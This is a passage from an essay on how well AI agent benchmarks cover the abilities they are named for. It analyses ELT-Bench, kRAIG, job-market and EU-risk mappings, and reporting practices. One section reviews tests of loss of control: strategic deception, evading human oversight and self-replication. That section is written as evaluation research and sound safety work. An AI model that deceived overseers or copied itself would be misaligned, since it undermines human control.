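Half the items would therefore have to move to a different part for the suite to match the work. The suite covers more than half the job by two other measures, since three of the four parts (75%) have at least one item and engineers spend 80% of their hours on those three. "Coverage" could refer to any of these percentages, so it's important to say which measure a figure uses.

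The overlap also depends on how finely the list divides the work. If the survey had combined transformation and upkeep, the combined row would have 50% of the work and 80% of the items, and the overlap would rise to 70% without any change to the suite.

The same weights can correct a score. Suppose an agent passes 1 of the 5 extraction items, 9 of the 15 loading items and 72 of the 80 transformation items. Its ordinary score is 82%. Weighted by hours, the three parts contribute 6, 12 and 27 points, or 45 in total. Upkeep, which the suite doesn't test, could add 0 to 20 points, so the weighted score is between 45% and 65%. This correction can work with an imperfect overlap, but every part needs enough items to estimate a pass rate, and the five extraction items are too few.

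Rater agreement needs correcting for chance because raters can easily agree by accident when one category is large. If two raters each labelled 80% of the items "transformation", 15% "loading" and 5% "extraction" at random, they would agree on 66.5% of them (0.80² + 0.15² + 0.05²). If they actually agreed on 90%, Cohen's kappa, the usual corrected measure for two raters, would be (0.90 − 0.665) ÷ (1 − 0.665) = 0.70. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban recommends Fleiss' kappa for three or more raters and Krippendorff's alpha when some ratings are missing. His recommended minimums are 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scoring and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system is deployed or complies with regulations. The last two are his own proposals, not established standards.

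### Agent benchmarks and the American labour market

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford mapped 72,342 tasks from 43 agent benchmarks, including OSWorld and SWE-bench, to human work. They used O*NET's 23 job families, such as legal work or management, and its 41 work activities, which they call skills. For weights, they used employment and wage figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. GPT-5 read each task's instructions and chose every job family and skill that applied.

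Three of the suites contain two-thirds of the tasks, so using every task would have been expensive and repetitive. The team instead drew tasks from each suite in batches of five until new batches added almost no new categories. This left 10,288 tasks, with about 300 from each of most of the larger suites. The results therefore describe what benchmark makers have built, without weighting suites by how much attention they get. SWE-bench, whose Verified subset appeared in most announcements of new models, counts no more than a rarely used suite of similar size.

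Wang and colleagues found that computer and mathematical work, mostly programming, dominates the tasks, although they put its share of US employment at only 7.6%. Other fields have few tasks even though people already do most of the work on computers:

| Job family | Share of the work that is digital | Share of mapped tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
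| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

*Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a newsletter article about the study, lists 8,622 computer and mathematical tasks. That would be 45% of the paper's total of 19,179, or about six times the field's share of employment. The total exceeds 10,288, presumably because a task counts once for each job family it belongs to. The ratio is rough because the article's count for management is about two and a half times what the paper's 1.4% implies.

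Wang and colleagues suggest that benchmark makers choose programming tasks because these are easy to describe and check. They also accept that better programming can speed up work in other fields, so focusing on software isn't necessarily a mistake.

The tasks also concentrate on two skills, getting information and working with computers, and seldom involve interacting with other people. The paper stresses that these two skills represent under 5% of employment, though its figures of 3.1% and 2.4% add up to 5.5%. Either number makes the skills sound rarer than they are, because the researchers divided employment among 41 skills, which gives an average skill only 2.4%. Nearly every office job involves getting information, so the imbalance comes from the large number of tasks that use these skills.

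Wang and colleagues report that the suites together cover 56.5% of the domain list and 85.4% of the skill list, which matches 13 of the 23 job families and 35 of the 41 skills. A category counts as covered if even one task falls in it. By this measure, the invented example would score 75%. According to the newsletter article, GDPval, a suite of 220 professional tasks, covers 47.8% of "work activities", but that figure matches 11 of the 23 job families. The headline of The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding* exaggerates in the opposite direction, with the claim that benchmarks ignore 92% of the labour market. That 92% is all work outside the computer and mathematical field, and many of the benchmark tasks belong to those other fields.

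The check on GPT-5's assignments is weaker than the high agreement rates make it look. The main text describes two annotators and 90 tasks, with agreement of 90.9% for job families and 89.3% for skills, while the appendix describes three graduate students and 20 tasks from each suite, with agreement of 92% and 93%. None of these figures corrects for chance. The annotators also judged GPT-5's assignments instead of making their own first, which makes agreement more likely. One disagreement was over a request to build a music recommendation system, which could belong to media or to computing. Choices like this could change programming's share, but it would probably still be the largest.

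### Benchmark questions and the EU's list of risks

Benchmark tasks can also be mapped to categories taken from regulation. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which gives the Code's text, specifies four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It also lists possible sources of risk, including 14 capabilities (things a model can do) and 10 propensities (things it tends to do).

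*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani et al., 2025) mapped 194,955 benchmark questions to 13 capabilities and 9 propensities. Gemini 2.5 Flash tagged the questions and could give each one more than one tag.

| Category | Type | Questions | Share of all questions | Average share per benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | Propensity | 104,640 | 53.7% | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | Propensity | 56,249 | 28.9% | 17.2% |
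| Lack of performance reliability | Propensity | 36,258 | 18.6% | 31.2% |
| Processing multiple modalities | Capability | 9,502 | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Capability | 31 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| CBRN capabilities | Capability | 17 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Operating autonomously | Capability | 5 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Evading human oversight | Capability | 0 | 0% | 0% |
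| Self-replication or self-improvement | Capability | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Automating AI research | Capability | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The study's best-known figures, 61.6% for hallucination and 31.2% for reliability, are averages over six benchmarks. Because the tags overlap, adding the two figures doesn't show that only 7% of the questions are about anything else. The averages for all the categories add up to about 136%. Each benchmark also counts equally, so the 790 questions of TruthfulQA have as much influence on the averages as the 115,700 of MMLU.

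The zeros follow largely from the choice of benchmarks. The other four were BBQ, CommonsenseQA, Big Bench Hard and Humanity's Last Exam, so the corpus consists entirely of questions with reference answers. Prandi and colleagues chose mostly tests that AI companies cite in public, and left out coding and mathematics because they saw little direct relevance to safety. None of the six includes a computer on which a model could copy itself or a monitor it could evade. Public suites such as MLE-bench, for machine-learning engineering, and WMDP, for knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, already covered some of the missing subjects. Caban therefore overstates the finding when he writes that these capabilities have no coverage in "the entire public benchmark corpus".

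Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that their corpus isn't exhaustive and that companies commission confidential tests from outside evaluators. They respond that such tests aren't part of the standard public evidence. That supports the narrower conclusion that a regulator can learn almost nothing about loss of control from the six question sets, however high a model scores on them.

Even the large numbers in the table partly reflect generous tagging. MMLU accounts for 88,648 of the hallucination questions, mostly because a wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination. It also has 6,649 text-only questions tagged for multiple modalities, such as a geometry problem that describes a diagram. Most of the 813 questions tagged for misalignment are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories.

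The team checked Gemini's tagging against expert labels on 597 questions. Kappa was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, and only the propensity score reaches the 0.80 that Caban proposes for regulatory reporting. A sample of that size would probably contain none of the 17 CBRN questions, so the check provides little evidence about whether Gemini can recognise the rarest categories. This matters less for the zero counts, because the format of the six benchmarks makes it unlikely that Gemini missed many relevant questions.

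The Code doesn't say which of these categories belong to which of its four risks, so Prandi and colleagues had to decide. They report coverage of 88.2% for harmful manipulation and 0.4% for loss of control. The manipulation figure is so high because they count hallucination and bias as components of manipulation. If they counted only questions tagged for the capability to manipulate, persuade or deceive, coverage would be 0.3% (642 questions), about the same as for loss of control.

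### Tests of loss of control since 2025

Researchers now have tests for all three empty categories, but not all of the categories have good ones yet. Automating AI research has the most tests, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes a growing set of benchmarks for it. For self-replication, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reproduces results from the UK AI Security Institute, which broke the process into separate tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent at the other tasks.

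In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) selected 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Three of the authors separately rated each study's construct validity, content validity and external validity (whether the result would hold in real use).

Strategic deception, which is closest to evading oversight, had the most evidence, with seven assessments, but Uuk and colleagues call it only "weakly plausible", their term for positive findings from tests with significant flaws. For autonomous replication they found just two studies, with opposite results. No study achieved high external validity. This may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties, because nobody can responsibly release an agent onto the internet to see whether it spreads. The models in these studies date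 from mid-2025 or earlier, so the review is better evidence about the tests than about what current systems can do.

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) took a more direct approach in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. They sorted 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four risks and gave loss of control its own score, so that category is no longer empty. They wrapped each item in a realistic scenario with made-up documents and a conversation history, which is closer to real use than an exam question. But in the published scenarios, the model only has to reply and has no system to act on. When the team checked the automatic grading against human grading, they included only five responses about loss of control.

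Emmerson and colleagues warn that coverage is uneven and that experts could reasonably assign benchmarks to risks differently. Users of their dashboard may not notice these limitations. In a survey of 21 people who had tried it, 20 felt they understood what a score represents, but only 10 felt they understood what it doesn't represent.

### What a map leaves out

A task tagged with a skill may not require it, as with OSWorld's spreadsheet task and τ-bench's refusal tasks. Wang and colleagues make a related distinction between relevance and representativeness, since a task can belong to a job and still leave out most of what makes the job hard. By their count, 27% of the tasks involve only one skill. To check a tag, researchers have to run agents, for example with the skill removed, or use statistical methods that look for patterns in scores.

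The choice of weights depends on what the map is for. According to the newsletter article, office and administrative work employs 18.2 million Americans and management 11 million, but managers earn more in total, $1,326 billion a year against $870 billion. Office work should therefore get more tasks if the weights represent the number of workers, and management should if they represent total pay. The tasks in JobBench, a suite from University of Washington researchers, instead reflect the work that professionals want AI to take over, according to ACTION, the research group that announced the suite.

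Measuring risk requires different weights again. In the invented example, upkeep takes 20% of the hours, but a neglected pipeline might cause half of the expensive failures. If the weights were 50% for upkeep, 20% for transformation and 15% each for extraction and loading, the overlap would fall from 50% to 40%. Hours and pay are irrelevant to the Code's categories. A model could cause harm by copying itself to another server just once, so a regulator would want good evidence about this ability even if it made up a tiny share of all test questions.

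Job lists also divide work into tasks that suit human speed, memory and training, and an agent may combine or skip some of them. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) records and compares how people and agents carry out tasks chosen to represent O*NET's skills. Agents also create work that an older list is unlikely to include, such as checking their output or deciding which systems they may use. Other useful work is missing because no employer would pay a person to do it, such as reading every line of a company's error logs each night. A suite could match O*NET's proportions exactly and include neither kind of work.

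## kRAIG: how to report a result that covers part of a benchmark's name

The paper on kRAIG, Cisco's agent for building data pipelines, warns that ELT-Bench mostly tests loading and transformation, but its abstract claims a threefold improvement in "extraction and loading success". The paper is a useful example of a partial result because it discloses most of what a reader needs to correct that claim.

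### Eight tasks and four systems

Siva and colleagues picked eight of ELT-Bench's 100 tasks at random, with difficulty spread evenly from simple to complex, and adapted them to the software kRAIG runs on. They gave these tasks to kRAIG, two agents from the original ELT-Bench evaluation, and a version of Spider-Agent that they had modified with new examples in its instructions, with more detail about the set-up and structure of a pipeline.

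| System | Language model | SRDEL (all source data loaded) | SRDT (transformation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5% (1 of 8) | 0% |
| Spider-Agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 25% (2 of 8) | 0% |
| Spider-Agent, modified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 75% (6 of 8) | 12.5% |
| kRAIG | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75% (6 of 8) | 25% |

The SRDT column has no counts because its unit is unclear. ELT-Bench counts data models, and a pipeline has about two on average, but Siva and colleagues define SRDT only as the success rate of transformations "measured across all runs". kRAIG's 25% could therefore mean 2 of 8 tasks, or 4 of 16 data models if the eight tasks contained that many. Its lead over the modified Spider-Agent would be one task or two data models, respectively.

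Besides warning about what ELT-Bench tests, Siva and colleagues also acknowledge that their test covers a small subset and that the tasks needed adapting. They list a test on the full suite as future work. They also include the modified Spider-Agent, a much stronger competitor that they could have left out.

### Claims that go beyond the test

The abstract reports "a 3x improvement" in extraction and loading and a 25% increase in transformation accuracy over "state-of-the-art agentic baselines". The first figure compares kRAIG's 75% with the unmodified Spider-Agent's 25%, but kRAIG shows no improvement over the modified version. The second figure must be a difference in percentage points, because the unmodified version scored zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. Against the modified version, the difference falls to 12.5 points.

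The claims in the main text have the same problem. The results section describes kRAIG as "substantially outperforming all baselines", although the table shows a tie on loading. The discussion claims significant improvements in extraction, loading and transformation over "established agents", a term that may exclude the modified Spider-Agent. Either way, SRDEL can't support a separate claim about extraction, because it combines extraction with loading.

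The modified Spider-Agent's results also cast doubt on Siva and colleagues' explanation for kRAIG's success, which is that it asks about missing details, such as whether a MongoDB database runs locally or on a managed service. Spider-Agent loaded just as many pipelines once its instructions contained more about the set-up, so the information itself may have mattered more than how the agent obtained it. Asking questions is still valuable outside a benchmark, where users often don't know which details an agent needs. But Siva and colleagues don't report who answered kRAIG's questions or what the answers were, and a fair report would include both.

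The unmodified agents scored less than half of what Jin and colleagues had found with the same models on all 100 tasks, where SRDEL was 57% for Spider-Agent and 37% for SWE-Agent. Chance could explain some of this, since an agent that passes 57% of tasks will pass two or fewer out of eight about 7% of the time. The adaptation may also have made the tasks harder for agents built for the original set-up. If Spider-Agent had matched its full-suite result, kRAIG's score would have been about 1.3 times Spider-Agent's instead of 3 times. The comparison also leaves out OpenHands, which reached 73% on the full suite with an older model than kRAIG's.

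Another experiment by Siva and colleagues comes closer to testing the kinds of extraction that ELT-Bench leaves out. They had kRAIG write 20 pipelines for each of three Hugging Face datasets and three GitHub repositories, then measured how similar the 20 programs for each source were to one another. The average similarities were between 0.90 and 0.998, where 1 means identical. This shows that kRAIG writes consistent code, but not that the code retrieves all the data.

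### How much eight tasks can show

With only eight tasks, the true success rate could be far from the measured one. The usual textbook formula for a 95% interval gives 45% to 105% for 6 successes in 8, which is impossible. The Wilson interval works better for small samples and never goes outside 0% to 100%. For a measured rate p on n tasks, its two ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

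| Result | Measured rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| kRAIG and modified Spider-Agent, loading | 6 of 8 | 41% to 93% |
| Unmodified Spider-Agent, loading | 2 of 8 | 7% to 59% |
| kRAIG, transformation, if the unit is tasks | 2 of 8 | 7% to 59% |
| kRAIG, transformation, if the unit is data models | 4 of 16 | 10% to 49% |
| Modified Spider-Agent, transformation, if the unit is tasks | 1 of 8 | 2% to 47% |

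The interval for 4 of 16 is probably too narrow, because data models in the same pipeline tend to fail together.

Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, especially when both agents attempted the same tasks. A better test uses only the tasks on which the two agents got different results. In the best case for kRAIG, it passed both of the tasks that the unmodified Spider-Agent passed, plus four more. If the agents were equally good, each of those four tasks would be equally likely to favour either agent, and all four would favour the same agent one time in eight. That is weak evidence for any improvement, let alone a threefold one. The evidence for kRAIG's lead over the modified Spider-Agent in transformation is weaker still.

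The right interval also depends on what the score is supposed to represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The Wilson intervals above are for claims about the wider population. A claim about just these eight tasks would have no sampling error from the choice of tasks, but it would still need repeated runs, because agents' results vary from run to run.

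Neither kind of interval accounts for work that the benchmark leaves out. If kRAIG ran all 100 tasks and passed 75, its interval would shrink to between 66% and 82%, but the result would still not measure web scraping.

### The fields of a coverage statement

A coverage statement is a short report of which parts of the named ability a score does and does not bear on. The problems in the kRAIG paper and in the earlier cases suggest nine fields:

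1. The ability in the benchmark's name.
2. What the tasks sample, and the main parts of the ability that they leave out.
3. What people supply to the agent, such as working connectors, login details or answers to its questions.
4. What the grader checks.
5. Results for each part, with counts as well as percentages, and the number of runs.
6. Any subset of tasks or changes to them, and how the testers chose them.
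7. Scores for simple baselines, such as a null agent or an existing agent with a better prompt.
8. The interests of the people who report the result.
9. Claims that the result supports, and claims a reader might make that it doesn't.

The benchmark's developers can write the first four once and update them with each version, so whoever reports a score has to add only the last five.

Here is a statement for SWE-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on ELT-Bench-Verified, the corrected version of the suite:

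| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Ability named | Extracting, loading and transforming data |
| Tasks | 100 new pipelines with 203 data models. Each loads data once from two to five kinds of source into Snowflake. No scraping, new connectors, continuous streams or upkeep. |
| Supplied to the agent | Login details, table descriptions, documentation, starting code, a connector for the web API, and a script that waits for loading jobs |
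| Grader | Row counts after loading. Row counts and all required values after transformation. |
| Results | Loading: 96 of 100 pipelines. Transformation: 66 of 203 data models. One run. |
| Subset and changes | All tasks, without 30 columns that had unreliable reference values. The original version gave 46 of 203. |
| Simple baselines | A null agent should score zero, because it loads nothing. On the original version, a text-to-SQL system from the 2025 evaluation built 15.3% of the data models when it only had to write the queries. |
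| Interests | The team that corrected the suite includes one of its original developers. |
| Supported | This agent can usually set up a first load through these connectors, and it builds about a third of the data models correctly. |
| Not supported | It can read a source that has no connector, keep a pipeline running, or do data engineering in general. |

The fields for subsets and baselines would have changed kRAIG's headline most. Its ELT-Bench result could read:

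kRAIG loaded all the source data in six of eight adapted ELT-Bench tasks and scored 25% on transformation. A Spider-Agent with improved instructions also loaded all the data in six tasks but scored 12.5% on transformation, and the original Spider-Agent loaded it all in two and scored 0%. Eight tasks are too few to show that kRAIG is better than the improved Spider-Agent, and they don't test kRAIG's web scrapers, crawlers or other custom extraction tools.

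These two sentences belong in the abstract. Siva and colleagues put their warning about extraction in the middle of the evaluation section, where someone who quotes the threefold gain may never see it.

### Existing forms and official guidance

Several existing forms cover some of this information. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 68 papers to propose a short summary of all of a model's test results. An EvalCard lists the kinds of input and output and the languages tested. For each test, it gives the ability, benchmark, metric, score and prompting method. Other sections are for safety tests and risk assessments by outsiders.

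The "ability" column could make the naming problem worse. The sample card for the model Qwen3-4B-Base lists the ability "Tool Integration", the benchmark BFCL v3 and a score of 57.6, but it has no field for which kinds of tool use the benchmark covers. An entry for ELT-Bench could likewise put "data engineering" next to a score of 96%, presenting the benchmark's name as if it were a finding. Dhar and colleagues suggest linking each benchmark to a BenchmarkCard, an existing form that explains what a benchmark measures and how to interpret its results. The link would supply much of the missing information, but they make it optional.

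*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a separate project with a very similar name, describes a website that gathers published results and documentation automatically to avoid paperwork. The site has 28 optional fields, including the definition of the construct, intended uses and known limitations, and it shows readers which fields are empty. It also records whether a result comes from the model's developer or an outside party. A summary view for non-specialists gives only what each benchmark measures, its main caveat and what it is for, which is close to a short coverage statement.

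In the project's audit of 635 benchmarks, the median benchmark had 10.7% of its fields filled, equivalent to 3 of 28. For agent benchmarks, no result had a recorded evaluation plan or recorded limits. Part of the gap may come from the website's sources, since only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching benchmark card. The median benchmark therefore probably had no card, even if its developers had documented it well in a paper. Both developers and outsiders had reported results for 180 model–benchmark pairs. Outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic details needed to repeat the test and developers gave none, a difference that is harder to explain by missing cards.

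*How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 3 December 2026) argues that tasks should have real business value, come from domain experts and be neither too easy nor too hard for the best current systems. It also calls for control submissions to check the grading and for diagnostic results instead of only an average, which corresponds to the reporting field for results by part. An empty answer is an obvious control, and would have exposed the flaw in how τ-bench grades refusal tasks.

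Government guidance comes closest to addressing what a test leaves out. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, represents ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. It tells evaluators to define precisely what they measure, acknowledge what they exclude, and measure the components separately, much as Bean and colleagues had recommended. It says they should also document what each benchmark claims to measure and how accurate that claim is, and inspect the test items where possible.

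That advice would have helped with most of the suites discussed so far, but the document excludes agent evaluations and the interpretation of results from its scope. It says many of its practices still apply to agents and refers readers to other sources for the rest, including the checklist by Zhu and colleagues.

It also recommends a NIST draft that does cover agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says the draft's reporting practices include measuring uncertainty, considering whether to release results for individual items, and qualifying claims. These correspond to the fifth and ninth fields of a coverage statement. The Princeton researchers wanted the draft to also make repeated runs a basic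 requirement. They run each task five times, because an agent that always fails the same tasks needs different fixes from one that fails unpredictably.

NIST's practices are voluntary, like the EU's Code of Practice. According to a footnote in the International Network's document, the Code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A developer could argue that a test meets all three requirements for the tasks it contains, without listing what it omits.

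There is little evidence that any of these forms changes what people report. Reuel and colleagues say that evaluators have not widely adopted forms they have to fill in by hand, so their website collects information automatically. Policy specialists they interviewed liked the result, and one called the time it saves "huge", but their approval doesn't show that reporting improved. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a NIST blog post by Keller, Steed and Bergman, still lists the best way to report AI evaluations as an open question.

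Forms can also leave out something important. *Measurement Without Validity* points out that EvalCards has no field for agreement between raters. In the paper's survey, 26 of 55 papers on evaluating agents reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Those 55 papers were chosen to cover known problems, so the share in the field as a whole may be different.

Emmerson and colleagues' survey of their dashboard's users suggests that even a completed form may not make clear what a score leaves out. The last field of a coverage statement addresses this, but nobody has tested whether it works. Researchers could test this by giving some readers only a score and others the score with a coverage statement, then asking both groups which jobs they would trust the agent to do.

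### When to split a score, drop the total or rename the suite

Separate scores make sense when agents can be good at one part and bad at another, and the difference would affect someone's decision. ELT-Bench already reports separate scores for its two stages. It could also report how many of its 835 source tables an agent loaded from each kind of source. The grader already counts the rows in every table, so this would need no new tasks. The breakdown would show whether an agent had trouble with MongoDB, for example, and give some credit for partial loads.

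Splitting a score makes each part less precise. When the success rate is near 50%, 100 independent tasks give a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points. Splitting them into four groups of 25 raises the margin for each group to about ±20 points. Eight tasks are too few to split, so a report of a result like kRAIG's should list each task with its outcome.

A total does more harm than good when its parts have no sensible common scale. If someone averaged ELT-Bench's two scores, an agent that copied all the data into the warehouse and never built a table would get 50%. An average can also rise when an agent gets worse, as it could with conflicting refusal tests. If users need a single number to choose between agents, the report should state the weights and explain whose priorities they represent. A company with well-maintained connectors might give loading a small weight, while one that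 takes in data from new suppliers every week might give it most of the weight.

Renaming is a bigger step because it makes older results harder to find and compare. It's worth doing when the suite leaves out something central to its name and the developers don't plan to add it. A qualifier can be enough when the name is defensible but too broad. ELT-Bench requires extraction, loading and transformation, so it could keep its name and describe its scope as "first loads through standard connectors". The qualifier should appear wherever the score does, including on leaderboards.

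A benchmark's name may need to change later even if it fitted the original tasks. Steunebrink recommends keeping tasks near the limit of what current systems can do. If ELT-Bench's developers followed that advice by removing the loading work that agents now nearly always complete, the remaining suite would be a transformation benchmark and should be renamed as one. They could instead keep the loading tasks to check that new agents haven't lost the ability, report that score separately, and add harder extraction tasks. That would be more work than changing the name, but it would give data engineers a test they don't yet have.

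## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Whether a developer should add tasks, repair the grader or rename a suite depends on how its name and content came to differ. The table below compares the cases. ELT-Bench has two rows because better models changed what it measures. kRAIG has no row because its results come from ELT-Bench tasks.

| Suite | What the name or its users promise | What it mostly exercises | How name and content parted | How people found out | Effect on scores |
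|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELT-Bench in 2025 | Extracting, loading and transforming data | Configuring ready-made tools and writing SQL | Not sampled: scraping, new connectors, upkeep | Coverage map, agents' records | Too low, largely because of one password field |
| ELT-Bench in 2026 | The same | Writing SQL | Loading no longer separates agents | Rerun with a newer model, audit of failures | Too low, because of faulty grading and reference answers |
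| OSWorld | Computer use | Office and system work, by mouse or by script | Another route: commands | Reading tasks, swapping the interface | Too high as a measure of GUI control |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Tool use in customer service | Leaving a database in the right state | Not scored: explaining a refusal | Null agent | Too high |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | Small, well-described repairs in Python | Not sampled: design. Another route: recall | Task audits, disguised code, extra tests | Wrong in both directions |
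| BBQ | Social bias | Reasoning about short passages | None of the four ways | Score patterns | Too low for models that reason badly |
| 43 agent suites together | Real-world work | Programming | Barely sampled: legal work, management | Map to US jobs | Unknown |
| Six public question sets | Evidence about systemic risks | Factual accuracy and bias | Not sampled: loss of control | Map to the EU's list | Unknown |

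The total score did not reveal the problem in any of these cases. The graders of the four named agent suites also check only what the agent produced, not how it produced it. This keeps grading easy and consistent, but it means that scripts, remembered fixes and agents that do nothing can pass.

BBQ's questions require an ability that the benchmark's name doesn't mention. The Snowflake password in ELT-Bench and the unguessable function name in SWE-bench Verified are requirements of the same kind. These cases add a fifth way that a benchmark's name can fail to match its content, since the other four all involve a named ability that goes untested. Extra requirements lower scores and shortcuts raise them, while an omission leaves the score accurate for the tasks that exist but makes the name too broad. SWE-bench Verified has all three faults, so a believable total score doesn't show that its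 tasks are sound.

### What each method costs and what it misses

The next table lists the detection methods in the order in which a tester could sensibly use them.

| Method | Cost | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading tasks and grader, with a coverage map | People's time, no agent runs | Parts of the ability that the suite omits or doesn't score | How agents pass or fail in practice |
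| Null agent | One very cheap run | Tasks that reward doing nothing | Omissions, and shortcuts that take some work |
| Auditing failures and passes | Expert time for every task | Faulty tasks and graders, answers that agents looked up | Omissions, and most answers that agents remembered |
| Removing or replacing the ability | At least two full runs per agent | Whether agents can pass without it | Whether an agent used it when it was available |
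| Disguised or newer tasks | New material and more full runs | How far scores depend on familiar material | Whether that familiarity is recall or useful knowledge |
| Statistical modelling | Results for dozens of agents | Abilities on which the agents differ | Abilities that no task requires or every agent has |

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, gives prices for the methods that need full runs, using data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests many agents under common conditions. The median run cost $22 on τ-bench's airline tasks and $163 on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, where the most expensive run cost $1,600. Most research groups can therefore afford to remove an ability from one agent and compare the results. Statistical modelling is harder to afford. The leaderboard's 242 runs cost about $46,000, and the seven benchmarks Ndzomga could use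 from it had results for only 13 to 38 agents each.

Besides cost, a reason for this order is that the early checks affect how to interpret the later ones. A tester who skips the null agent might put τ-bench's refusal tasks into a statistical model and find a group of tasks on which weak agents do surprisingly well. The tester couldn't tell why from the model and might invent an ability to account for it. A tester who removes the graphical interface from tasks that are already broken will see little change and may conclude that the interface doesn't matter.

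No single method is enough. Only reading the tasks can reveal work that they all leave out, because every other method takes the tasks as given. But reading doesn't directly show what agents do. Even the quickest check therefore needs some reading and at least one run, and a null agent is the run that takes the fewest resources. Audits should also cover both failures and passes, because checking only one of them pushes scores in one direction.

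### Can a narrow suite still rank agents correctly?

Someone who only wants to know which agent is better may not need to know which capability a suite tests. If abilities rise together, the agent that writes the best SQL is probably also the best at extracting data, and a suite that tests only SQL will still rank agents correctly.

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, has developed a careful version of this view. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview from October, describes him as believing benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". His book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), sets out familiar complaints, such as that researchers overfit to test sets and that results don't carry over to the real world. In an essay of the same title for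 the institute, he accepts these complaints but points out that benchmarks have driven progress for decades. He thinks this is because models tend to keep their order across datasets even when their scores change a lot. He therefore calls rankings, rather than scores, "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

The best evidence for this comes from ImageNet. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images by the original procedure and retested well-known models. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. *ImageNot* (2024), which Hardt co-wrote, introduced a dataset that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as possible, with noisy images from the web. The researchers trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

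Hardt doesn't extend this claim to today's language models. Developers train them on different and often secret data, so one model may simply have had more practice at a test than another. He compares this to a weaker student who has crammed for an exam. Benchmarks for language models also tend to combine many tasks into one ranking, which creates the same problems as combining votes in an election. Adding a few weak models can change the order of the top models.

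Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured the effect of unequal practice by ranking 61 models on 24 benchmarks. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For the models as released, τ averaged 0.52, so two benchmarks ordered roughly 76% of pairs of models the same way. They then trained every model on each benchmark's own practice data before testing it. The average rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The share of variance in scores explained by a single component also rose, from 70% to 86%.

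This supports the idea that models' potential abilities rise together. But users mostly choose between models as released, and for those the two mathematics benchmarks agreed only slightly better (0.55) than benchmarks in general. The models also ranged in size from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Such large differences make it easy for benchmarks to agree, whereas the agents at the top of a leaderboard are usually close. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and none tested agents. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement in agreement from a method that doesn't need practice data, but its evidence also comes from models answering questions rather than agents.

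### Rankings of agents in new settings

In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) argue that rankings of agents based on total scores do not carry over to new settings. They propose judging rankings by predictive validity, which they define as the correlation between agents' ranks on the benchmark and their ranks in a new setting. Their position paper reports no new experiments and draws on seven earlier papers and on 14 unpublished studies that all extend AssetOpsBench, a suite of industrial maintenance tasks.

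The main numbers come from a competition on that suite, which Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) describe in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*. Every team used the same language model, LLaMA-3-70B, and wrote code to improve how agents either planned or carried out a task. Teams could see their scores on 11 public scenarios. The organisers then ran each team's entry that scored best on these on 11 hidden scenarios about unfamiliar kinds of equipment.

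| Track | Teams compared | Different public scores | Average public score | Average hidden score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 20 | 8 | 54.0 | 42.7 | 0.69 |
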